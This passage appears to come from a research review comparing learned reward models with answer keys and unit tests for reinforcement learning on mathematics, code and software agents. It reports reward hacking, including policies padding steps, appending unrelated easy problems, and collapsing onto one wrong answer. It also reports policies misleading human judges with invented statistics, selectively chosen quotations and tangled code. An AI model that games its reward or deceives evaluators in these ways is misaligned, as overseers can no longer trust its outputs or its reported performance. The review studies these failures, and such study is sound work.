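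Other runs suggest that the benefit of a learned checker depends on how often the rules fail. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a language model, reports that model-based checkers outperformed rules by an average of 2.0% on science and mathematics tasks after 450 training steps. On the easily checked problems of Tao and colleagues, two policies, each trained with a different model-based checker, reached 58.6% and 58.1% accuracy, compared with 58.3% for the rules.

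A more accurate checker can also fail much sooner. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that takes the problem, the correct answer and the solution, and returns a score between 0 and 1. They trained it on 58,700 solutions that a rule-based checker and a language model had marked the same way. On a test of checking mathematical answers, it was 89.4% accurate, compared with 79.9% for rule-based checking.

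Hong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with the learned reward, without updating that reward further. Average accuracy on five test sets fell from 54.6% to 29.2%, while training with the rule-based reward raised it to 57.5%. (The paper gives 38.9% for the collapsed policy, but its five individual scores average 29.2%.) A 1-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 38.5% to 24.8% with the learned reward and rose to 42.2% with the rule-based one. Before the Qwen policy collapsed around step 120, it had reached about 58% on MATH500, as good as the final result with the rule-based reward. Its learned reward then jumped to nearly 1.

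### Learned rewards that match the answer key without it

In two studies, policies trained on rewards that never use the correct answer did as well as or better than policies trained with the answer key. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had a 32-billion-parameter model check every step of about 64,000 solutions 16 times, and used the majority verdict on each step as its label. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model to write a reason and a verdict for each step, then a final verdict on the answer. In the main experiment, the policy's reward was only the final verdict, given as 1 or 0.

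Rahman and colleagues used this learned reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. Average accuracy on MATH500 and two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, reached 41.1%, compared with 38% for training on the answer key. A reward decided by coin flips left accuracy at its starting level of 29.7%. Across six test sets, accuracy was 47.4% with the learned reward and 43.9% with the answer key.

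Some of that lead comes from very few problems. Each of the two AIME tests has 30 problems, and when the policies answered each problem once, their scores differed by exactly one problem on each test. Averaging 16 answers per problem gives a more reliable comparison, in which the leading policy scores 45.2% across the six test sets and the other scores 41.4%.

The written reasons were essential. A reward model trained to give step verdicts without reasons produced a policy with 34.0% accuracy on the three test sets, and one that gave only a final verdict produced a policy with 33.5%. Both are below the 38% reached by training with the answer key. Rahman and colleagues suggest that reasons provide richer feedback, but the policy receives only a 1 or a 0, so the reasons can help only by improving that verdict. The reward model may also improve on the answer key by rejecting right answers reached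 through faulty steps, although none of the runs isolates this effect.

Using majority votes directly as the reward did not work. In that run, the most common answer among the policy's own 16 solutions served as the answer key. Accuracy at first kept pace with that of training on the real answer key, but it collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

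The successful reward also needed a strict response format, with exactly one answer and nothing after it. Without this format, the policy attempted the problem and then added an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the reward model marked the whole response as correct. Rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, and test accuracy fell to nearly zero.

Padding returned when they made the step verdicts part of the reward:

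reward = 0.4 · (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 · final verdict

When the reward is the fraction of steps that are correct, a policy can raise it by splitting easy steps. If 8 of a solution's 10 steps are correct, adding 10 more correct steps this way raises the fraction from 0.8 to 0.9. On one problem, the policy went from 19 steps to 39. Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the policy learned to put its whole solution into a single step. Step verdicts worked best when they were used only to select which steps of a solution to reinforce, with a score of 44.0% on the three test sets. Under this method, correct steps in failed solutions and incorrect steps in successful ones had no effect on training.

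Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used a 26-billion-parameter judge built by their own company. The judge reads a problem and a solution and gives a probability, p, that the final answer is correct. They adjusted this probability with two numbers fitted to 1,024 solutions whose correctness was known:

log-odds of the reward = 1.04 · (log-odds of p) − 0.56

For example, a probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71. The rewards are meant to be calibrated, so that 71% of solutions with a reward of 0.71 are correct.

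Qwen3-1.7B was trained for 100 steps with each reward and tested on MATH500, with four attempts at each problem. A problem counts as newly solved if the model failed all four attempts before training and succeeded at least once afterwards.

| Reward | Accuracy | Newly solved | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.2% | | |
| Coin flips | 72.8% | 25 | 22 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 31 | 15 |
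| Answer key | 76.9% | 32 | 12 |

Training with the judge's reward produced 98% of the gain from training with the answer key. In the control run, which used coin flips as the reward, 25 problems still became solvable, mostly by chance over four attempts, so the counts for the other rewards need to be compared with this baseline. After subtracting problems that stopped being solvable, the net gain in solvable problems was 3 with coin flips, 16 with the judge and 20 with the answer key.

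The judge's decision training may not be the reason for its success. An ordinary language model built on the same base, with its own calibration, brought the policy to 75.5%, too close to 76.8% to establish a difference. Each reward was tested in only one training run, and even the comparison with the answer key is uncertain by more than 1.5 points in either direction.

On harder problems, training with the judge matched training with the answer key less closely. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained new policies for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed, with partial credit for correct steps added to the reward. Training with the judge raised MATH500 accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training with the answer key, so it achieved 61% of the answer key's gain. The difference is within the margin of error, but accuracy on the training problems was also lower with the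 judge. The judge was overconfident on these problems, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when 17% were.

### Combining the two rewards

The answer key provides no signal when every attempt at a problem fails, and this is where a learned reward has the most to add. Tao and colleagues combined the two in a method called HERO. The checker first separates a problem's solutions into right and wrong. The reward model's scores then rank the solutions within each group, rescaled to a number t between 0 and 1:

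wrong: reward = −α + 2α · t

right: reward = 1 − β + 2β · t

With α and β at 0.05, incorrect solutions receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and correct ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model therefore can never make a solution that the checker rejects score higher than one it accepts.

On the easily checked problems, the Qwen policy scored 62.0% when trained with HERO, 58.3% with the checker and 56.4% with the reward model. HERO's lead was larger on two test sets with hard-to-check answers, which GPT-4o graded. The scores there were 66.3% with HERO, 57.1% with the checker and 54.6% with the reward model.

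Most of the benefit came from ranking wrong solutions against each other. Accuracy on the easily checked tests was 59.4% with no ranking, 60.3% with ranking only among right solutions, 61.4% with ranking only among wrong solutions, and 62.0% with both. Averaging the checker's reward and the reward model's score instead gave between 55.9% and 58.7%, depending on the weights. A reward model ten times larger made little difference, so separating the solutions into groups mattered more than the quality of the scores.

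HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. Removing this weighting lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 60.8%. The weight multiplies all the rewards for a problem by the same number, which GRPO would cancel when it divides by their standard deviation. The weighting can therefore have an effect only in a version of GRPO without that division. If HERO's version includes it, the 1.2-point drop is due to chance.

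Agnihotri and Kapoor tried a similar combination on their hard problems. A correct answer earned 1, and a wrong one earned up to 0.5, depending on how much of the solution came before the first error. For example, if the judge was certain that the first error was in step 4 of 5, the solution earned 0.5 × 3/5, or 0.3. The policy trained with this reward reached 75.7%, too close to the answer-key policy's 75.3% to count as an improvement. Padding before the error could raise this reward too, but the policy's answers did not become longer than the answer-key policy's during the 50 training steps.

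*RLPR* (2025) gives another argument for partial credit: if the right answer is 200, 199 is generally better than 1. It reports that adding a probability-based reward to the checker's score improved training on mathematics. But closeness is a doubtful guide in many problems, since 199 may come from worse reasoning than a 20 caused by a misplaced decimal point.

Hong and colleagues instead used the checker to keep the reward model up to date. In their method, Cooper, only the reward model scores the policy's solutions. At each training step, the rule-based checker selects a solution it accepts, and a language model rewrites that solution to reach a wrong answer. The reward model then trains to score the original above the altered version. The checker suits this purpose because the training needs only some reliable examples of right answers. In the researchers' test, 96% of the answers the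 checker accepted were right, even though it recognized only 63% of all right answers.

These updates prevented the collapse. The Qwen policy finished at 58.0%, compared with 29.2% with the fixed reward model and 57.5% with the rules. For the Llama policy, the figures were 42.7%, 24.8% and 42.2%. The half-point advantage over the rules is too small to mean much. Fresh comparisons had a similar effect on the 2017 Pong agents.

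### Reward models trained on general preferences

The learned rewards discussed so far were all built to judge mathematics or correctness. A reward model trained on preferences about all kinds of requests would provide a test closer to ordinary preference learning. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* trains policies on two such models, Skywork-Reward-V2 and Athene-RM-8B. For comparison, it also trains policies on AceMath's reward model and on two checkers that use the right answer.

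Tests on fixed solutions give some reason to expect a larger gap with general reward models. Hong and colleagues found that five such models were 47% to 53% accurate at judging whether a mathematical answer was right, on a test where guessing gives 50%. Agnihotri and Kapoor examined Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on 26 million preference pairs. Its scores, read as probabilities, implied that 90% of a set of answers were correct, when only 47% were.

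However, both tests compare scores across different problems, while GRPO, like best-of-n, compares only responses to the same problem. A reward model can therefore fail these tests and still be useful in training. Its usefulness depends on its errors within each problem and how easily the policy can exploit them.

The main results of *Tulu 3* do not provide the missing comparison, because its checker training started from a model already trained on preferences.

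### Why some policies held up and others collapsed

The runs that replaced the answer key or rules entirely allow a direct comparison. A negative gap means that the learned reward did better.

| Learned reward | Parameters, reward model / policy | Receives the right answer | Gap | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, fixed reward model | 1.5 / 1.5 billion | Yes | 28.3 | Below zero |
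| Tao and colleagues, Qwen policy | 7 / 4 billion | No | 1.9 | 81% |
| Tao and colleagues, OctoThinker policy | 7 / 8 billion | No | −0.5 | 112% |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor, all problems | 26 / 1.7 billion | No | 0.1 | 98% |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor, hard problems | 26 / 1.7 billion | No | 1.2 | 61% |
| Rahman and colleagues, with written reasons | 14 / 7 billion | No | −3.5 | 137% |

Access to the right answer does not explain the difference, because both the reward model with the worst result and the fine-tuned checker that accepted gibberish had it. Having the answer helps a model judge ordinary solutions, but it does not protect against outputs that the model never learned to reject.

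Step-level information helped or hurt depending on how the reward used it. Adding up step scores and rewarding the fraction of correct steps both led to padding. Step verdicts were useful when the policy could not increase its reward by changing the number of steps, as with Delta, or when they were used only to reach a single final verdict.

A limit on the total reward removes the incentive for endless padding but not other kinds of exploitation. Hong's reward model could never give more than 1, but the policy still learned to get nearly 1 without solving the problems.

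The size of the judge may matter more. Rahman and colleagues and Agnihotri and Kapoor both used judges larger than the policy, and Rahman's labels came from an even larger model. Policies most clearly exploited Huang's and Hong's rewards, which had passed accuracy tests but came from models with only 1.5 billion parameters. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that their result may partly reflect a strong model teaching a weak one. A developer training the strongest available model would not have that advantage. Size alone is not enough, since Rahman's 14-billion-parameter reward models without written reasons did worse than the answer key on the three main test sets.

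The length of training also limits what the successful runs can show. Agnihotri and Kapoor's policy produced 256 solutions per step, or 25,600 in total. Rahman and colleagues used 4,096 solutions per step (16 for each of 256 problems), and their majority-vote reward collapsed after about 600,000 solutions. Hong's fixed reward model also did about as well as the rules for about the first 120 steps, so a comparison that stopped there would have found almost no gap.

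## Reinforcement learning in code with either reward

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The results can serve directly as the reward, as an answer key does in mathematics, or they can label the comparisons used to train a reward model. Researchers can therefore train one policy on the test results and another on the reward model. Because no human judges the programs, human judging errors cannot explain a gap between the two policies.

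### Preference pairs made from test results

Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, started from 124,000 public coding questions. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each question and invent about 20 tests for it. Many of the tests were wrong, so a stronger coding model wrote a program for each question and the researchers deleted every test that this program failed. This left about 87,000 questions and 1.38 million tests.

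They then sampled 16 programs per question from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the model they later turned into the reward model, and ran the tests. A program with pass rate s(i) counts as better than one with pass rate s(j) if

s(i) > 0.8, s(i) > s(j) + 0.4, and s(j) > 0

Of three programs that pass 18, 9 and 0 of 20 tests, only the first two form a pair. The required margin of 0.4 in pass rate excludes pairs that differ by only a few tests. Programs that fail every test, often because of a small syntax error or a missing package, are also excluded. The researchers fitted the reward model to the remaining 300,000 or so pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula.

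Under this rule, the labels differ from the test-based reward used in training. A preferred program may fail almost a fifth of its tests, while the policy trained on tests earns a reward only if its program passes all of them. The reward model also never learns from programs that fail completely, much as the chess programs never learned from positions too lopsided for annotators to mention. Neither reward detects mistakes on inputs the tests omit, a limit that Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*.

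### One reward model and three starting policies

Zeng and colleagues trained three models with each reward, using the same algorithm and the same set of harder questions. The table gives four of their nine benchmark scores and the average of all nine. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test models on writing short functions, BigCodeBench on writing programs that use software libraries, and LiveCodeBench on solving contest problems.

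| Starting model and reward | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | LiveCodeBench | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 73.2 | 67.7 | 38.4 | 29.0 | 49.6 |
| Reward model | 77.4 | 71.2 | 39.0 | 30.3 | 51.5 |
| Tests | 77.4 | 68.3 | 40.2 | 30.1 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base, before training | 53.0 | 62.9 | 40.2 | 28.7 | 44.4 |
| Reward model | 75.6 | 67.2 | 36.8 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
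| Tests | 78.0 | 69.3 | 43.2 | 28.5 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, before training | 86.0 | 71.4 | 41.8 | 34.2 | 55.2 |
| Reward model | 84.1 | 72.8 | 42.0 | 35.0 | 55.3 |
| Tests | 84.8 | 71.7 | 43.3 | 34.9 | 55.9 |

For the two instruction-trained models, the gaps are −0.6 and 0.6 points. Each figure comes from a single run, and one HumanEval problem accounts for 0.6 points, so neither result is evidence that one reward is better.

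The gap for the base model is 3.2 points, and the policy trained on the reward model recovered an average of about 60% of the gain. It recovered 90% on HumanEval+, but on BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench it ended about three points below where it started. Training on the tests raised the BigCodeBench score and left the LiveCodeBench score almost unchanged.

Zeng and colleagues suspect that the policy exploited errors in the reward model. A learned reward that kept rising as the scores fell would be evidence for this. A simpler possibility is that a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, writes more broken programs, and the rule for making pairs had removed many such programs from the reward model's training data.

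The same reward model was more useful for choosing programs than for training. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 57.8 when the reward model picked the best of 64 programs, compared with 55.3 after reinforcement learning. A perfect checker choosing from the same 64 would have reached 78.9.

### Training directly on the pairs

DPO trains on preference pairs without a reward model. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with PPO on two sets of programming contest problems, APPS and CodeContests. In PPO training, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

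Each DPO training pair had one correct and one incorrect program. For CodeContests, the first version took both programs from the dataset, so the model had written neither. In the second version, the model wrote new programs in rounds, and the tests labeled them. On APPS, the researchers used only the second version, with five programs per problem. If all five failed, they used a solution from the dataset as the preferred program.

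The results below are for Code Llama 34B. For each CodeContests problem, the public tests filter 1,000 sampled programs, and 10 are then submitted. The problem counts as solved if at least one of the 10 is correct. An APPS problem counts as solved if at least one of five programs is correct.

| Training | CodeContests | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
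| Supervised model, before training | 15.2% | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| DPO on the dataset's pairs | 0.0% | | | |
| DPO in rounds | 3.2% | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO on the tests | 22.4% | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Mistaken preferences cannot explain the 22.4-point gap on CodeContests, because correctness determined which program won in every pair. Replacing the dataset's programs with the model's own narrowed the gap by only 3.2 points. The remaining 19.2 points could come from the DPO loss or from data that was still partly out of date, because the model changed within each round. On APPS, the borrowed solutions added more programs that the model would not have written.

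Rafailov and colleagues noted that DPO can shift probability to outputs that appear in no training pair. If the reference policy finds both programs in a pair equally likely, the loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), where a and b are the trained policy's probabilities for the preferred and rejected program. The loss therefore falls whenever b shrinks by a larger factor than a, no matter which outputs gain the lost probability. After one pass through the CodeContests pairs, the policy produced many meaningless code fragments.

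Two other experiments suggest that the pairwise format was not the main problem. Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO matched GRPO in mathematics when it learned from new solutions generated throughout training. Zeng and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs derived from tests. Their largest average gap was 3.2 points, though they used easier problems and smaller models.

The PPO results also depended heavily on tuning. With a batch of 64 and none of the improvements that Xu and colleagues recommend, PPO with test-based rewards lowered the introductory APPS score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the training signal brought the score to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a reference policy that slowly follows the trained one to 44.4%. A comparison using untuned PPO would have put DPO 16 points ahead. Tuned PPO did not improve the 7-billion-parameter model, which went from 30.0% to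 29.4%, so the share of gain recovered is meaningless for that model.

### A reward model that beat the tests

In *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), policies trained on a learned reward did better than policies trained on the tests used to label the reward's training data. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on tests for 250 steps, using DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 problems with carefully checked tests. They discarded the programs from the first 100 steps and made 52,574 pairs from the rest, each with one program that passed every test and one that failed at least one. They added solutions to unrelated problems as rejected examples, so that a policy could not earn a high reward with good code for the wrong task.

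They used these pairs to fine-tune Skywork-Reward-V2, the general reward model that did poorly at judging mathematical answers. During policy training, a response earned zero unless it contained exactly one block of code, with valid syntax. Responses that met this condition earned ln(1 + exp(z)), where z is the reward model's score. This value is always positive, so valid code earned more than invalid code.

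The table shows average scores on four coding benchmarks for policies trained on the DeepCoder problems, with the share of gain recovered in brackets.

| Reward | 8-billion-parameter policy | 14-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Tests | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 29.3 (36%) | 35.1 (45%) |
| AceCoder's reward model | 33.2 (68%) | 38.2 (87%) |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 (113%) | 43.3 (158%) |

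The Skywork row, with gaps of 7.7 and 4.0 points, is the closest of these to ordinary preference learning. Part of the loss came from invalid code. With CodeScaler's syntax check and score formula added, the smaller policy trained on Skywork's scores reached about 32.0, or 58% of the gain.

Zhu and colleagues attribute CodeScaler's lead to its graded scores, which can rank programs that all fail the tests. Partial credit can help a lot, but it doesn't have to come from a learned reward. Ma and colleagues trained policies with a program verifier, which tries to prove that code meets a formal specification for every input. The starting model passed 66.1% of one set of test tasks. A pass-or-fail reward raised this to 71.0%, and a reward for the share of the proof completed raised it to 93.5%. The policies that CodeScaler beat had only pass-or-fail rewards from tests, so rewarding each test passed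 might have closed the gap.

CodeScaler's lead on other problems depended partly on the carefully checked DeepCoder tests used to label its training pairs. On rStarCoder, a set of problems with automatically generated tests, the 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 22.0 on three benchmarks when trained on those tests and 23.7 when trained on CodeScaler. When the policy was trained on a version of CodeScaler built from KodCode, another set with automatically generated tests, it averaged only 21.2.

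That cannot explain the lead on DeepCoder, where both rewards relied on the same tests. But CodeScaler had already learned from many labeled attempts at those problems, and producing those attempts required a full training run on the tests. The comparison does not count the compute used for that run.

Zhu and colleagues then added 20,000 generated problems without tests. The 8-billion-parameter policy trained with CodeScaler reached 39.6, one point more than before. The policy trained with AceCoder's reward model got steadily worse during training, and the one trained with Skywork's reward model collapsed. Its responses became extremely long while the learned reward fell, so this was not overoptimization.

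### Software agents trained on tests, a model, or both

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the reward model that was better at selecting programs was worse as a training reward. Skywork's model averaged 41.2 when it picked the best of eight programs, compared with 38.2 for a small version of CodeScaler with 1.7 billion parameters. But the policy trained with the small CodeScaler scored 35.4, while the policy trained with Skywork's model scored 29.3, or 32.0 with the syntax check and score formula.

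*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch with software agents, which are language models that fix a reported fault in a real code repository by reading files, editing them and running commands over many turns. The learned reward predicts correctness. A model reads the record of the agent's work and the final code change, then answers yes or no to whether the fault is fixed. The reward is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The final version of the model trained on about 100,000 records labeled by tests.

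Two early versions improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training a policy with the first went smoothly, but training with the second became unstable and collapsed. Shum and colleagues point to two advantages of the first version. It was 9.5 percentage points more likely to score a random successful record above a random failed one, and its calibration error was about a third as large. To compute calibration error, the researchers sort records into ten groups by score and average the difference between each group's mean score and its success rate, weighted by group size. A group with a mean score of 0.9 and a success rate of 60% has an error of 0.3.

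The case for ranking ability is stronger than the case for calibration, because adding 0.2 to every score makes calibration worse but changes nothing for algorithms such as GRPO, which compare only attempts at the same problem. The two versions also had different training data. The first was trained on a mixture of agents and task collections, and the second on one collection and other models' attempts, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of ranking ability, calibration and training data.

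In the main comparison, the policy and the reward model both started from a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, so the reward model was no larger than the policy. When the researchers combined the rewards, work that passed the tests received 1 plus the reward model's score, work that failed received the score alone, and unfinished work received the score minus 0.5. The score lies between 0 and 1, so failed work could never receive more than successful work. Tao and colleagues used the same safeguard in mathematics.

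| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| SWE-RM | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Both | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Poorly calibrated model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Training on SWE-RM alone came within 1.3 points of training on the tests in every column. On SWE-bench Verified, the main benchmark, the policy trained on SWE-RM improved faster at first but less later. The combined reward reached 54.8% there, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The poorly calibrated reward model, trained on only 5,000 records, was about as good at selection, but its policy finished 8 to 15 points behind the one trained on tests.

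### A preference reward in a production model

When DeepSeek trained R1, it scored code with tests and mathematics with answer keys, and it used no learned rewards for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that policies tend to exploit learned rewards in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining the reward models takes a lot of computing and complicates the process.

For general requests, DeepSeek used its helpfulness model. To make the training pairs, it had a language model rate each pair of responses four times, with their order shuffled. It kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. None of the questions called for reasoning, and the helpfulness model scored only the final summary that a user would read, not the reasoning before it.

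An appendix plots this helpfulness reward during training alongside the policy's performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The reward trends upward while performance falls. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as reward hacking, in which the policy exploits flaws in the reward model instead of becoming more helpful.

The curve is good evidence that a production-scale policy can score higher on a learned reward model while getting worse at tasks with checkable answers. The Codeforces results avoid the main weakness of the gold-model experiments because they do not come from another reward model.

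However, the curve doesn't establish that the helpfulness model was wrong, because that model wasn't built to measure Codeforces performance. Even a perfect measure of helpfulness could produce the same curve if training on ordinary requests eroded the policy's programming ability. The drop in mathematics that Lanchantin and colleagues saw after training on chat requests is ambiguous in the same way. People's ratings of the responses during the run would help settle the question. Falling ratings would suggest that the policy was exploiting the helpfulness model, while rising ratings would suggest a trade-off between two real abilities.

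A single curve also cannot show how often such a decline happens or how many steps it usually takes. Measuring the gap between policies trained with each reward would require a second policy, trained on tests from the same starting point.

DeepSeek responded by keeping the preference stage short. The final round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added preference rewards and general requests only in the last 400. Over the round, the model's Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029, and its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges responses to general requests, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. Training with test-based rewards continued throughout, which may have hidden any damage that the last 400 steps did to the model's programming.

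## What human judges approve when the right answer is known

The mathematics and code experiments used almost no human labels, so they leave out the mistakes people make when judging difficult work. Wen and colleagues studied these mistakes by training policies on imitations of human approval and then asking people to judge outputs whose correctness was already known.

### Two tasks and three training rewards

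The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words). The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the right answers.

Wen and colleagues trained this policy separately on two reward models. The general one learned from 38,716 preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses to their own prompts. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 human verdicts on single answers and their arguments, so only the general one learned from preferences in the strict sense.

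The programming task used contest problems from APPS, with 34 tests per problem on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed them all. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people check code. In a pilot study, judges relied on simple tests of their own, writing 2.4 per program on average and avoiding complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The training reward was 1 for a program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. A test counted as simpler if more programs from the starting policy passed it.

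This reward correlated at 0.59 with human ratings, close to the 0.63 between two people's ratings. It is a weak checker, not a learned reward, so the programming results apply to preference learning only as far as the imitation is accurate.

Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing whether an output came from the policy before or after PPO training. The freelancers had the passage and three minutes per answer, enough to read about a fifth of the passage at 250 words a minute. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote. Judges earned more for correct verdicts.

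### More approval for wrong answers

| Training reward | Approval (points) | Correctness (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | −1.8 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | little change | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | little change | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

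The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Without that restriction, the approval rate could have changed because the policy failed different questions after training. Approval of wrong outputs rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points in programming.

The figures for the general reward model also reveal where the extra approval came from. Adding the approval rate to the error rate counts wrong but approved answers twice and every right answer once, so

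share wrong and approved = (approval + error rate − correctness) / 2

The change in this share is (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2, or 9.3 points. Nearly all of the 9.4-point rise in approval therefore came from wrong answers. With the task-specific reward model, the judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

Reduced effort by the judges does not explain the change. The freelancers used their full three minutes for both policies, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the freelancers in the two reading experiments and for nine of the ten students.

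### How the policies won approval

On the reading task, the policy made up evidence both before and after training. The evidence was sometimes nonsense or supported the other answer before training, but it was more convincing afterward. On a question about redirecting money to open-access journals, the trained policy defended the wrong answer with invented statistics about billions of dollars in economic benefits. The judge agreed and gave the statistics as a reason.

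The trained policy also selected real quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a judge who checked them. Its arguments were more consistent than those of the starting policy, which sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other partway through, making its mistakes easy to spot.

In programming, the trained policy's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a judge wrote, while the starting policy's wrong programs usually failed the first test. In one pair, the starting policy's program passed 58.1% of the full set of tests and the trained policy's passed 32.6%. The starting policy's program was clear enough that the judge found its error by reading it. The trained policy's program was too tangled to follow, so the judge wrote three tests, and the program passed them all.

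As expected, training on simple tests produced programs that pass simple tests. The programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, which is more surprising because the reward did not depend on readability. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Other studies have found similar behaviour after ordinary training. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), preference training raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%. It also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording, and statements that are true but misleading. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) found that the rate of fabricated citations in openly available models rose from 4.8% before any training in answering requests to 56.7% afterwards.

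A preference model that looked only at the surface features of citations chose the later models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because those answers cited more. But on whether reward caused the fabrication, Naboulsi's answer is "possibly, but not proven". Models that have learned to follow instructions may instead supply citations because they were asked to. Separating the two explanations would require changing the reward during training.

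### Policies trained on the right answers

In an appendix experiment, Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness, rewarding them for choosing the right answer in the reading task and for passing all the tests in programming. People then judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose on both tasks, whereas it had barely changed when the reward imitated human judgement.

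Human approval would have ranked the less accurate policies above the more accurate ones. Approval rose only slightly, or fell, when policies were trained on true correctness, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less than with the imitated rewards. In the reading task, the reward depended only on the answer chosen, so nothing in training encouraged better arguments. Judges often marked themselves unsure, which counted as disapproval. In backgammon, agreement with the expert similarly ranked the weaker networks above the stronger ones.

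Training a policy only on correctness can also make its solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. Rewarding only the final answer gave the highest accuracy, but people with limited time found the solutions hard to judge.

An alternative to training the policy only on correctness added a smaller model, the verifier, that learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The policy alternated between an honest role, in which it earned reward for right solutions that the verifier scored highly, and a deceptive role, in which it earned reward for wrong solutions that did the same. The two models trained in alternating rounds. People became better at judging the honest solutions and worse at judging the deceptive ones. However, the honest solutions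 were less accurate than those of the policy trained only on correctness.

No person took part in the training loop, so whatever made the deceptive solutions convincing to a small model also convinced people. This supports a necessary step in Wen's explanation, that a policy optimized against a learned reward can learn behaviors that fool human judges who had no part in its training.

### The missing stories

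Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, offer a simpler explanation for the lack of progress on the reading task. Wen's code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length, before giving it to the policy. The reward models received no story during policy training. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that they contained too little information to settle 86% to 89% of the questions.

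If 12% of the questions were answerable, a policy that got all of those right and guessed the rest would be correct 56% of the time. The starting policy was already at about 52%, so it had little room to become more accurate, but it could still become more persuasive. The reward models, which unlike the human judges did not have the whole passage, could not distinguish a true argument from a false one that sounded equally good.

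Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original training result, in which the learned reward rose while accuracy slipped, and found that the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, prompted the policy to reason before answering, and revised the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. A reward model trained on general preferences can therefore be used to train a policy to read accurately when both have the text.

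Another run kept the new model and prompts but removed the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the learned reward rose. The missing stories therefore explain why the policy learned so little, but not the small decline in accuracy. The critique, however, attributes the exploitation of the reward model entirely to the missing stories.

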